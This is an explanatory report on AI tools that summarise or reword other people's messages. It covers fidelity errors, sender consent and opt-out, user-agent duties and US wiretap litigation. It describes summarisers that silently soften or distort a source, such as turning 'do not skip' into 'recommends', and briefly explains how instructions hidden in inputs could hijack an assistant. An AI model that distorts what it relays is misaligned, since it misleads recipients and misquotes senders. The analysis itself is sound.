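# AI assistants that summarise or rewrite other people's messages: consent, opt-out and fidelity

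## What these tools do to a message

Phones, email programs, web browsers, news feeds and accessibility tools now use artificial intelligence to shorten or reword what other people wrote, either before the reader sees it or while they are reading. In this report, "assistant layer" means software of this kind. The sender is whoever wrote or published the original, whether a friend, a company, a newsroom or an app developer. The recipient is the person who reads the original or the AI's version of it. The provider is the firm that makes and runs the assistant layer, such as Apple for the iPhone's summaries or Google for those in its own app. Recipients generally have some dealings with the provider, if only by owning the phone, but senders may have none and may never learn that the software shortened or reworded their message.

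### One notice, four versions

Suppose a clinic has to tell its patients that blood tests are moving. It sends this notice through its app and by email, and posts it on its website:

> From Monday 14 December, Hillside Clinic's blood-test service moves from Park Road to 8 Mill Street. Please keep your booked time. If you are having a fasting test, eat nothing after midnight; water is fine. If you take warfarin, do not skip this test. Call us if you cannot come. Do not stop any medicine unless your doctor has told you to. All other appointments stay at Park Road.

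One patient with the app has several alerts on her phone, which the software condenses on the locked screen to "Clinic moves to Mill Street 14 Dec; eat nothing after midnight." This is mostly wrong, since only the blood tests move and only some patients have to fast. In her inbox, the one-line preview of the same notice reads "Blood tests move to Mill Street from 14 December. Keep your booked time." This is accurate but doesn't mention warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose users need regular tests.

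Another patient opens the clinic's web page and asks his browser for a summary. He gets the new address, the fasting rule with its condition intact, and the sentence "The clinic recommends that patients on warfarin attend." The clinic had told those patients not to skip the test, so the summary changed an instruction into a recommendation.

A third patient has a brain injury and finds dense text hard to follow, so she selects the notice and asks for a simpler version. The result is longer than the original and includes two sentences the clinic didn't write: "Some blood tests only work if your stomach is empty" and "Warfarin is a medicine that stops blood clots." Both are true, and without them she might not have known which instructions applied to her.

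The clinic is imaginary, but all four kinds of tool exist. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current iPhone software, describes summaries of "long or stacked notifications". AT&T's *Summarize*, a tutorial for the previous version, covers emails. BGR's *8 Cool New iOS 27 Accessibility Features* mentions that iPhone users can already get an article summarised on request, and Google has offered a tool for simplifying web text since 2025.

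These roles can change with each message. If the first patient writes back to ask whether she has to fast, she becomes the sender and the clinic's receptionist becomes the recipient. On its website the clinic is also a publisher, a sender that makes content available to the public on the web or in an app, as a newspaper does.

### The choices a provider makes

What happened to the notice in each case depended on four design decisions. One is the operation, or what the software does to the words. Before AI summaries, a phone alert usually showed an excerpt, the opening of the message cut off where the space ran out: "Hillside Clinic. From Monday 14 December our blood-test service moves from Park…" 9to5Mac's *Notifications in iOS 18.1 could be the killer Apple Intelligence feature* (2024), an enthusiastic early review, complained that such excerpts rarely held enough to judge whether a message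 needed attention. So it is often fairer to compare an AI alert with a truncated sentence than with the full notice. Still, an excerpt fails only by leaving things out, because every word is the sender's. A summary draws on the whole message and, in the form now common, rewords it in new sentences. Researchers call this abstractive summarisation, and *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes its typical error as content that the source does not support.

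Rewording differs from summarising, at least in intention. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) describes the Google system behind the Simplify feature and separates three aims: a summary may drop information, an explanation often adds some, and a simplification should do neither. These aims are hard to keep separate. In the medical passage the paper uses to show the system's value, part of the gain came from defining "emphysema" and "fibrosis", which seems close to adding information. Still, in a randomised trial with 4,563 people, those who read simplified texts scored 4 percentage points higher on comprehension questions than those who read the originals, and 15 points higher on medical research texts.

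Translation changes a message's language and transcription changes its medium, but both aim to keep everything else. Providers also combine operations. AT&T's tutorial covers phone calls that the iPhone records, transcribes and then summarises. If the transcript contains a misheard number, the summary can repeat it with no sign of the error.

The tools also differ in when they act. According to Apple's guide, the recipient turns on notification summaries and picks the apps they apply to, after which the summaries arrive automatically. Simplify works only on demand. In *How Simplify in the Google app makes complex text easier to understand*, Marini (2025) describes how the reader selects a passage and taps a button. That reader knows she is looking at an AI's text, whereas someone glancing at a locked phone may have forgotten that she ever turned summaries on.

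Placement matters for much the same reason. A replacement summary appears where the sender's words would have been, and the original appears only after a further tap. An added summary appears beside or above an original that stays visible. The browser prototype in *On-Demand GAI Text Simplification*, from the US accessibility research centre CREATE, is an added version with extra safeguards. It is meant to show the original and simplified text side by side on request, with links from the simplified sentences to the statements they came from. But whether a version is an addition or a replacement depends on what the recipient can use. For example, the generated subtitles that Apple (2026) announced across its devices in May supplement the speech for a hearing viewer but are the only version available to a deaf viewer.

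The last decision is where the model runs. Apple's subtitles come from speech recognition on the device, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Intelligence Powers New Accessibility Features for iPhone, Mac*. Simplify sends the selected text to one of Google's Gemini models and streams the result back. Running the model on the device keeps the sender's words off the provider's servers but limits the model's size. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) compared models on summaries with a limit of 100 words. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest models scored worse for misleading or fabricated content and were worse at keeping to the limit. Across all the models, summaries ranged from one word to 904. Phones run better models today, so these scores are dated, but the trade-off between privacy and model size is likely to last longer.

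For the clinic's notice, a plausible set of decisions would be:

| Tool | Operation | Timing | Placement | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | Summary, merged with other alerts | Automatic | Replacement | Device |
| Inbox preview | Summary | Automatic | Replacement | Device or server |
| Browser summary | Summary | On request | Added | Server |
| Simplified version | Rewording, with some explanation | On request | Added | Server |

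### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, so the clinic's seventy-word notice is a little over ninety tokens. To get a summary, the software gives the model the notice and an instruction such as "summarise this in one line". The model computes which tokens are likely to follow, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the line is complete.

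Nothing in that loop checks the new sentence against the notice. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) stress in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated sentences with the same confidence, and that a model summarising a research paper may attribute findings to it that it never reported. Such fabrication is usually called hallucination.

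Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next word. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the data, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that large models seldom misspell. One-off facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that after this stage a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. In a simplified setting, they also tie the hallucination rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training lowers the rate, but most of the tests developers use to compare models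 give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

A summariser has an advantage that those proofs do not cover, because it can take the date the blood tests move from the notice instead of relying on stored knowledge. But models use the text they are given imperfectly. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) describes models falling back on stored knowledge even when the relevant text is available, and finds that they underuse information that comes late in it. The clinic's notice ends by saying that everything else stays at Park Road, and the phone alert left that out. *Embers of autoregression* (2024) found that models tend towards probable wording even in mechanical tasks such as reversing a list. "Clinic moves" is presumably a more common phrase than "blood-test service moves".

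Training a raw model to be a well-behaved assistant may itself introduce distortions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently depart from a source they were supposed to follow. One pattern is softening, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or "suggests". Another is adding evaluative words that are not in the source. The browser summary softened "do not skip" to "recommends", a change that is hard to catch because the sentence is fluent and on topic.

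*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) distinguishes factuality, whether a summary is true, from faithfulness, whether it matches its source. If the clinic had mistyped the date as Monday 15 December, a summary that gave the correct date, Monday 14 December, would be factual but unfaithful. Fidelity is about the match with the source: how far an AI's version keeps what the original said without false additions or misleading omissions. Ardila and Kakarmath's automatic checker sorts failures of fidelity into loss, gain and distortion. The phone alert distorted the move and lost the warfarin instruction, while the simplified version gained two definitions that helped its reader.

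### AI-mediated communication

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define the field of that name as communication between people, carried by technology, in which a software agent acts for one of them and pursues that person's goals "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Two of the dimensions they use to describe such systems have proved especially useful. Magnitude is the extent of the change, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message. Autonomy is the degree to which the AI can operate on messages "without the sender's supervision". The others include the medium, the goal the system optimises for, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver. Software that only ranks or filters messages falls outside the definition, so it covers the iPhone setting that summarises alerts but not the one that moves urgent alerts to the top.

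In *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025) sort existing tools by how much they change a message and how far they act on their own. The writing aid Grammarly makes small changes and leaves the user in control. Gmail's Smart Reply supplies a whole answer, but the user chooses whether to send it. The researchers found little research on systems that make large changes on their own, so they built a prototype, a chat in which each person talks only to an agent standing in for the other. The agents change messages on purpose, such as by dropping angry outbursts from a political argument, and the researchers call this "modulation" instead of error. Anyone setting a fidelity standard would have to decide whether deliberate changes count against a tool.

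The field developed around AI that acts for the sender. Hancock and colleagues observed that most tools of the time did so, and expected receivers to use AI more later. Phone alerts and inbox previews have since proved them right, but the field's vocabulary fits these tools awkwardly. Autonomy is defined as freedom from the sender's supervision, and the clinic supervises none of the four tools. By that definition, the simplifier is as autonomous as the phone alert, although the patient asked for the simplified text and had the original open. It makes more sense to measure the sender's and the recipient's supervision separately, which would distinguish the simplifier from the alert, since neither party supervises the alert much.

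Research in the field still mostly concerns senders who chose to use AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), which uses the same definition, collects findings that people trust a text less when they believe AI wrote it, and see a sender's use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. When a patient's phone garbles a clinic's alert, however, the clinic has not chosen to use AI. The older studies that Hancock and colleagues cite give mixed evidence on whether the patient would blame the clinic or the phone. After a failed conversation, people held their partner less responsible if AI had suggested the replies, but readers of misspelled text blamed the writer and not the spellchecker.

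According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), an AI that composes for someone affects how the message is worded, whereas an AI that summarises does not affect how the sender words it but removes some of what people use to check that they have understood each other. The patient with the alert sees no odd phrase that might prompt a question, and the clinic does not know what she read. Both may be satisfied, so an evaluation that measures only satisfaction would miss the failure.

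### Consent, opt-out and fidelity

Someone who objects to an assistant layer may be objecting to any of several things, and the clinic's case helps to pull them apart.

Consent is about permission to process a message at all. If a patient on warfarin emails her clinic about unexplained bleeding, the clinic's mail program might send her text to a server and summarise it for the receptionist. Even if the summary is flawless, there is still the question of whether the mail program's provider needed permission and, if so, whether the clinic could give it or only the patient could.

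An opt-out lets a sender refuse to have a message summarised or rewritten. After the fasting alert, the clinic might want phones to show its notices word for word. The switch in Apple's guide would not help, because the recipient controls it. The clinic would need its own setting or a preference signal, a machine-readable statement attached to content that lists the uses its owner allows or refuses. A refusal that covered every tool would also apply to the patient with the brain injury. CREATE's stated purpose is to let people with disabilities simplify text "when and how they need it" instead of relying on whoever produced it.

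Fidelity concerns how well the result reflects the original message, regardless of who consented. A material error would lead a reasonable recipient to believe or do something the original did not support. For example, a patient with diabetes who has an ordinary blood test at four in the afternoon might read "eat nothing after midnight" in a rewritten message and go without food all day. In one public case, Apple switched off notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in early 2025. According to Gadget Hacks, the BBC had objected that the summaries distorted its alerts. The inbox preview is a harder case because it contained nothing false, but a patient on warfarin who read only that line would not have learned that she must call if she could not come.

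## Deciding whether the sender is owed anything

The clinic from the last section would like its notices to reach patients as it wrote them, but that wish alone gives it no claim on Apple or Google. A provider could answer that the patient owns the phone and switched the summaries on, and that the clinic has never had a say in how she reads her messages. That answer is good enough for some tools but not for others, so anyone building or auditing an assistant layer has to work out which kind theirs is before spending money on permissions, opt-outs or testing.

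### The reader's-tool argument

A reader may skim a letter, or ask a secretary to summarise it, without the author's permission, and the author has no grounds for complaint. Some argue that the reader may therefore ask her phone to summarise it too, and that the company that wrote the phone's software needs no more permission than the secretary did.

Web engineers call a browser a "user agent" because, like a secretary, it acts on behalf of the person using it, fetching and displaying pages. In its *Privacy Principles* (2025), W3C, the consortium that develops the web's technical standards, expects such software to "operate exclusively in that person's interest". In the *Ethical Web Principles*, which it has also formally endorsed, W3C holds that people must be able to "change web pages according to their needs" and promises to put benefits to web users ahead of benefits to content providers.

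Robin Berjon, who co-edited the privacy document, developed the idea in his paper "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents". (A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests before their own, as a lawyer must for a client.) The writer Cory Doctorow describes the paper in a 2024 post on his blog Pluralistic, *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*. One of his examples is a colour-blind reader whose browser changes a page's colours to ones the reader can see. On this view, the browser should do what its user wants even when the page's creator "violently objects".

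*User Agents* (2026), an October note from W3C's architecture group, counts AI systems that summarise web content as user agents. That puts them in the same category as colour filters, though a summary changes a page far more. The note has less standing than the other two documents, since neither W3C nor its members endorse notes of this type. Its definition covers only software that deals with websites. The note mentions that people have called email programs "mail user agents" since at least the late 1980s, but leaves them out. Applying the idea to inbox previews and phone alerts is therefore an analogy, though a reasonable one, because a mail program also fetches and displays other people's words for its user.

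Readers' freedom to interpret messages for themselves is a strong argument that a summariser doesn't need the sender's permission. If a patient needed the clinic's consent to get the gist of a notice, she would also need it to ask her daughter. The argument shows much less about accuracy. A patient who skims a notice badly misleads herself, but if she relies on her phone to tell her what the clinic said and the summary is wrong, a company has misled her. Her freedom to misread the notice doesn't excuse that.

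When a user agent transforms content in ways the user can't readily observe, W3C expects it to give "meaningful visibility into the sources it relied on" and to put the user's interests above those of the firm that made it. An unlabelled alert that hides the clinic's words would not meet that standard even if the clinic were owed nothing.

The condition about the maker's interests is probably the harder one to meet. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish AI agents that users control from those controlled by the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce. They expect the company-controlled kind to deepen surveillance and lock people in. A phone maker's built-in summariser looks closer to that kind. If a provider summarises news mainly to keep readers inside its own app, the summariser serves the provider's interests,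 and the provider can't use the reader's freedom to justify it.

### The speaker's-name argument

Doctorow's post summarises Berjon's work, and Berjon had no more right to veto it than the clinic has to veto a secretary. But Doctorow's readers know they are reading Doctorow, so they can attribute any mistake about the paper to him, and the post links to the original.

A phone alert blurs that separation. The AI's text appears beside the clinic's name and logo, where the clinic's own words used to be, so a patient will naturally take it as what the clinic said. She may accept sloppy summaries for herself, but she can't waive the clinic's interest in not being misquoted to her. Most of the case for owing senders anything rests on that interest, and publishers have already sued over a version of it, claiming false attribution.

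Senders also argue that they get blamed for the assistant's mistakes. The findings that Hancock and colleagues cite on this are mixed, but a mistake can make work for a clinic even if every patient correctly blames the phone, because the clinic's receptionist still has to take the calls.

Another complaint is that recipients may not know that anyone changed the words. A provider can largely fix that with a label. The sender still has some interest, because a patient who sees "summarised by AI" knows who chose the wording but will assume the content came from the clinic, and so will go to Mill Street if the summary reads "Clinic moves to Mill Street".

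Scale also affects what the provider owes the sender. Suppose a secretary handles twenty messages a day and garbles one in a thousand. She makes a mistake about once every ten working weeks, and the clinic can ring her to correct it. A provider with the same error rate and a hundred million summaries a day makes 100,000 mistakes daily, and the clinic has nobody to ring about them. No single mistake is worse than the secretary's, but the provider can be certain that mistakes will happen, and a habit such as softening "do not" into "recommends" will recur across all its users. Regulators have imposed duties on go-betweens on weaker grounds than these. US rules require operators who relay phone calls for deaf people to pass on every word unless the user asks for a summary.

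### Four messages

The two arguments pull apart once they meet actual messages.

In the first case, the patient opened the clinic's web page and asked his browser to summarise it. He knew he was asking a machine, he asked about that specific page, and he had the original in front of him, so the reader's-tool argument covers nearly all of the case. The clinic could fairly complain that the summary used "recommends" for an instruction, but it is owed only a summary free of material errors, which the provider owes the patient anyway.

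The phone alert is different, although the patient did choose it in a sense. She decided once, perhaps months ago, to switch summaries on, and that covered every notice the clinic would ever send. If the provider had shipped the feature switched on, she would not have made even that choice. W3C holds that a pre-installed default doesn't change whom a user agent must serve, which seems right. But that doesn't settle whether the patient chose to read a paraphrase, and the provider can appeal to her freedom as a reader only if she did.

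Here the clinic has a claim as well as the patient, so it can complain too. This matters because a patient who fasts needlessly for an afternoon blood test may never find out that the summary on her phone was misleading. The clinic will hear from several such patients and can work out what happened. It also has a decent claim to be able to refuse summaries, since the patient loses little by seeing the old truncated excerpt instead.

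Now suppose a man's father has died, and an old friend texts him: "I keep thinking about your dad teaching us to sail. I'm so sorry." His locked screen reads "Shares a memory of your father and offers condolences." This contains no false addition, and the omission would not lead him to do anything wrong, so it passes the test for fidelity. Most people who had written the text would mind all the same, because the wording was what they were sending. (He might mind too.)

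Even here, recipients are free to choose how they read their messages. A widow with two hundred cards may ask her sister to go through them and tell her who wrote. But the man with the phone hasn't asked anyone to condense his friend's text, and his friend can't be expected to look for an opt-out setting while writing to him. An opt-out that depends on the sender's effort is close to useless for messages like this. A default of showing personal messages word for word unless the recipient asks for something else would work.

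A public safety alert reverses most of this. Suppose a water company sends "Boil tap water in Eastfield before drinking it, until Friday. Washing is safe," and the phone shortens it to "Eastfield water unsafe until Friday." Some people will stop washing, and others may not learn that boiling makes the water drinkable. Accuracy matters more here than in any of the other cases, while consent hardly matters because the company wants everyone to read the alert and pass it on.

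A flat ban on rewording a water company's alert would hurt people who need it in another language or in simpler words. A better rule is probably to keep the original on the screen and put any AI version beside it. The duty here is also owed mainly to the public. In the *Ethical Web Principles*, W3C bases the need for verifiable sources on the integrity of public information more than on the publisher's own interest. The water company benefits incidentally, as the source people need to verify.

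### What AI developers say about people their assistants do not work for

Two of the leading developers have published how they want their models to treat people other than the customer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for those Claude acts for: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model, and their users. Everybody else in a conversation is a non-principal. In one example, which is close to an assistant layer, Claude translates for someone. The person who wanted the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not. Anthropic wants Claude to still care about the other person's wellbeing, and in a negotiation to be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests".

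Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main writers, say Claude should act on its principals' instructions and weigh the interests of third parties. They also say it should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it is interacting with. In the translator case, it is then fairly clear that the other speaker can't tell Claude what to do but can expect it not to distort her words.

The sender of an email is harder to classify, because she usually isn't in the conversation. Anthropic calls her message a conversational input, a category that also includes search results and shared documents. Claude should treat any instructions in such an input as information, not as commands. So if a newsletter contains the line "Please do not summarise this email", Claude should notice the line but be guided by its principals.

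OpenAI (2025) reaches the same result in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 text, quoted material and tool results, such as those from web searches, have no authority by default, but a higher-ranking instruction can grant it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the same revision loosened this rule slightly, so that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority if that fits what the user intends.

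These rules exist because otherwise anyone could hide a command in a web page and take over the assistant that reads it. They also mean that a sender can't opt out by writing a refusal into the message. A refusal works only if the provider has the software around the model detect it, or instructs the model to honour it.

OpenAI sets the bar fairly high for harm to outsiders. One of its three stated goals is to prevent its models from causing serious harm to "users or others", and it lists sharing inaccurate, potentially damaging information about a person as an error. A badly summarised boil-water alert might reach that bar, but a summary that turned a clinic's instruction into a recommendation probably would not. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes it announced in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the assistant's account of its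 own limits, and none of those it named deals with third parties.

Both documents describe aims, and OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Askell and Carlsmith note that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A provider running a small model built only to condense alerts could not assume that either standard applies. Google's Simplify, for example, uses neither company's models.

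### Whether loyalty to the recipient leaves room for the sender

Lawyers have spent about a decade on the related problem of making technology companies loyal to their users. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) makes a similar case, drawing on the duty that trustees and company directors already have not to serve themselves at the expense of the people who trust them.

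In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks writes that Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. He attributes this to a poor fit between digital platforms and fiduciary law rather than to the idea itself. Fiduciary relationships normally involve a defined purpose, a real act of delegation by the client, and a client made vulnerable by trust, and digital platforms generally lacked all three. Marks thinks AI systems marketed as advisers or therapists are a better match.

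Assistant layers match unevenly. Their purpose is narrow, which is to convey what a message said. Someone who asks for a summary has clearly delegated the reading, but someone who never changed the default setting has delegated very little. Trust and vulnerability are greatest where the recipient sees only the AI's version. On this reasoning, the phone alert creates plenty of vulnerability with very little delegation, which is an uncomfortable combination for its provider.

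None of this yet helps the sender, and at first it may seem to hurt. *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, proposes that developers and deployers of AI agents owe loyalty to the user. Under the proposal, as summarised by the trade news site Forkast, the agent would act in the user's sole interest. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June would put similar duties into US law. If only the recipient's interest counts, a clinic that objects to a summary of its message would seem to have no standing.

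That reading conflates two duties that the same literature separates. *Loyal Agents*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project on trustworthy AI agents, includes both a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which means using reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm "to others". A lawyer works for one side but still may not lie to the other. Under the duty of loyalty, the provider may not sacrifice the recipient's interests to the sender's or its own. That doesn't permit the provider to misquote the sender, which usually wouldn't benefit the recipient anyway.

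The sender's and reader's interests sometimes diverge. Someone who gets angry emails from a former partner may want the insults removed, just as the agents in Aoyama and colleagues' prototype removed them from political arguments. A tool can do that for her when she asks, and she knows that the calm version isn't what he wrote. If it softens his messages without telling her, that wrongs them both. She might, for example, agree to meet him without knowing that he had just threatened her.

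Loyalty to the user can be compatible with honouring a sender's refusal. W3C allows a user agent to help its user make a "credible commitment" to a page, in which the user accepts a limit on what they can do later in return for content they otherwise couldn't get. In W3C's example, browser makers feared in about 2012 that copyright owners would keep their films off the web, so they agreed to build in copy protection through a system called Encrypted Media Extensions. Mark Nottingham's *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* more broadly describes user agents as a form of collective bargaining on behalf of their users. Browser makers could strike a similar bargain over summaries if publishers would otherwise lock their articles away.

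Doctorow objects that the video system blocks tools that adapt films for colour-blind viewers or remove flashing that can trigger seizures. A no-rewording rule modelled on it would likewise block tools that reword messages for the patient with the brain injury.

### Matching the duty to the tool

The first row of the table describes the mildest tool, and each later row shows the effect of adding one feature. When several features are present, the strongest entry in each column applies, except that a sender's refusal should give way if the recipient cannot use the original without the tool. The strengths are judgements based on the arguments above, and legal duties may be stricter.

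| Feature of the tool | Permission from the sender | A way for the sender to refuse | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient asks for this summary; original stays visible | Not needed | Weak | Moderate: no material errors |
| Runs automatically after the recipient switches it on | No change | Moderate | Strong |
| Runs by default, without any choice by the recipient | No change | Strong | Strong |
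| Replaces the sender's words | No change | Strong | Strong: original one tap away |
| Shows AI text under the sender's name | No change | Strong | Very strong: label it as AI's wording |
| Handles private messages | Strong if the text leaves the device | Strong: show verbatim by default | Moderate: wording matters as well as facts |
| Handles health, safety or money | No change | Moderate: original stays on screen | Very strong |
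| Reaches millions of recipients | No change | Strong: a signal that software can read | Strong: test before release, correct afterwards |
| Provider uses the message for its own ends | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Recipient cannot use the original without the tool | No change | Gives way to the recipient's need | Very strong: this is the only version they have |

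## Reading private messages: whose permission is needed

When a patient on warfarin emails her clinic about unexplained bleeding, the clinic's mail program has to process the whole message to summarise it for the receptionist. The patient has never accepted the terms of the company that runs the program. The receptionist is free to use help with her email, but that doesn't settle whether the company may have the patient's words. Laws against intercepting other people's communications, which are much older than AI summaries, govern that question.

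### One email under US federal law

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting an electronic communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. Whether a summariser does this depends partly on timing, because the Act protects messages in transit rather than in storage. A program that reads each email on its way to the inbox runs more risk of breaking the Act than one that reads a delivered email when the recipient clicks a button. The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages and lets users authorise access to messages intended for them.

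Even if the software intercepts the email, the Wiretap Act allows it when one party to the email has agreed. The clinic is a party, so if it accepted terms that clearly describe the summaries, federal law doesn't also require the patient's permission.

The main guidance on how clearly terms of service must describe the reading of messages comes from *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs accused Google of reading emails to target adverts and build profiles of people. Google pointed to its terms of service, which reserved the right to "pre-screen, review, flag, filter, modify, refuse or remove" content. Judge Lucy Koh read that as consent, at most, to screening for objectionable material. Another clause said that adverts "may be targeted" to stored information, but she found this showed only that Google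 could read messages, not that it would. She held that consent can cover one purpose and not another. So a clinic that has agreed to summaries has not thereby agreed to let the provider train its models on patients' emails.

Plaintiffs now often rely on an exception to the Act's one-party rule. A party's consent is no defence if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy). Another exception favours providers, and covers equipment that a communications company uses "in the ordinary course of its business". When people who did not use Gmail sued, the main dispute was how far this second exception extends.

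### Senders who never used Gmail

Some plaintiffs in the 2013 case had no Gmail account and had only exchanged emails with people who did. Google argued that they had implicitly consented, because everyone who uses email knows that computers process it.

Koh rejected this. The cases Google cited involved messages sent to recipients such as an undercover police officer. They showed that a sender accepts the recipient keeping a record, but not that a sender accepts a third-party company reading the message on the way. She wrote that inferring consent from the mere act of emailing a Gmail user "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

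The ruling went against senders on one claim under California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which generally requires the consent of all parties. Section 631 bans reading a message in transit, and Koh held that it applies to email. Section 632 bans eavesdropping on confidential communications, and she dismissed that claim because the recipient of an email can so easily forward or print it. She saw no contradiction, because confidentiality depends on what the recipient is likely to do with a message, while consent depends on whether the sender authorised the outsider. The patient, for example, has accepted that the receptionist may show her email to a nurse, but not that an outsider may read it.

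These were rulings on whether the claims could go forward, with the plaintiffs' allegations taken as true. In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because consent would vary from person to person. By July the last of them had dropped their individual claims, and there was no trial.

Daniel Matera then sued on behalf only of people who, like him, had never had a Gmail account. This reduced the consent problem, because nobody in his proposed class had accepted Google's email terms. The same court's decision in *Matera v. Google Inc.* (2016) depended on the ordinary-course exception. Google argued that any legitimate business purpose should qualify. Judge Koh required "some nexus" between the need to intercept and the ability to provide the service, because otherwise a company could exempt any profitable practice by calling it routine. Google had stopped scanning its education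 customers' email for advertising in 2014 while still providing the email service, which suggested that it didn't need to scan. Another judge in the same district had read the exception more broadly, and the appeals court had not ruled on the question.

The Gmail privacy case ended in a settlement. MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018) reports that Google accepted an order not to process email content for advertising before delivery. MediaPost's *Google's Settlement Over Gmail Scans Moves Forward* adds that the ban would last only three years and that class members would get no money. An inbox summary written for the recipient would not have breached the order. Neither case produced a final judgment on what a provider owes an outside sender.

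### The suits over AI features

The recent case closest to the clinic's is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. RingCentral, a phone company, supplied dental clinics with a service that transcribed calls live, summarised them and rated the caller's mood. A caller sued under the federal Act. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, report that a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026 because the listening was essential to what RingCentral sold, an "AI-powered business communications platform". The judge thought this was true under either reading of the ordinary-course exception. According to the defence lawyers' blog Inside Class Actions, even refining the AI with call data counted as "at minimum incidental" to the service.

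By that reasoning, a provider whose clients pay for summarised email has a good federal defence, probably a better one than Google's, because summaries, unlike adverts, serve the person reading the email. But *Lisota* is one trial court's decision, the judge left the plaintiff free to try again, and the plaintiff had brought no claim under state law.

The sender's consent starts to matter under state law, because California, Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania require both the clinic and the sender to agree. Providers usually answer that they are only the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder, rather than an outsider. Federal judges in California disagree about when this defence works. Some accept it unless the provider actually uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others reject it if the provider could use them that way, even if it doesn't.

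In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a case about an AI that answers phone orders, Judge Susan Illston adopted the stricter "capability" test over the "extension" test and let the claims continue (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant to Proceed*, 2025). A judge in San Diego did the same that November in a case about call-analysis software. Under the capability test, a provider that promises not to train on messages may still be a third party if nothing stops it from doing so.

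Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them, has been sued over its alleged use of the words it transcribes. Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued in August 2025, alleging that the company failed to get sufficient consent from the people in the conversation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025). Other suits joined his. Otter replied that it only provides a service at the account holder's direction.

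In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) attributes her decision to plausible allegations that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. No later ruling has surfaced, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

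The plaintiffs also have a federal claim, even though Otter's account holders agreed to the recording. According to lawyers at the firm MoFo, the plaintiffs get round the one-party rule by alleging that Otter intercepted the meetings for a tortious purpose, namely taking participants' words to train its speech-recognition systems. If that theory holds, training on an outsider's message would turn a lawful summary into an unlawful interception. A similar suit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, concerns a notetaker that captures sound from the user's own computer, so the others on the call don't see it. On some plans, Granola allegedly uses anonymised meetings to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Bleicher and Landis (2026) point out in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the complaint stresses that participants without an account cannot opt out.

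*Thele v. Google* is the suit that concerns email directly. According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the complaint alleges that Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet were opt-in until Google switched them on for all accounts around 10 October 2025. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, which they needed for standing to sue in a US federal court. Vivian Wen reports on Inside Class Actions that they had listed sensitive information Gemini could have reached but had not identified anything it "actually accessed or used". They also could not get an order against future harm, because they could turn the feature off. They filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026), and Bleicher and Landis still listed the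 case as pending on 22 October.

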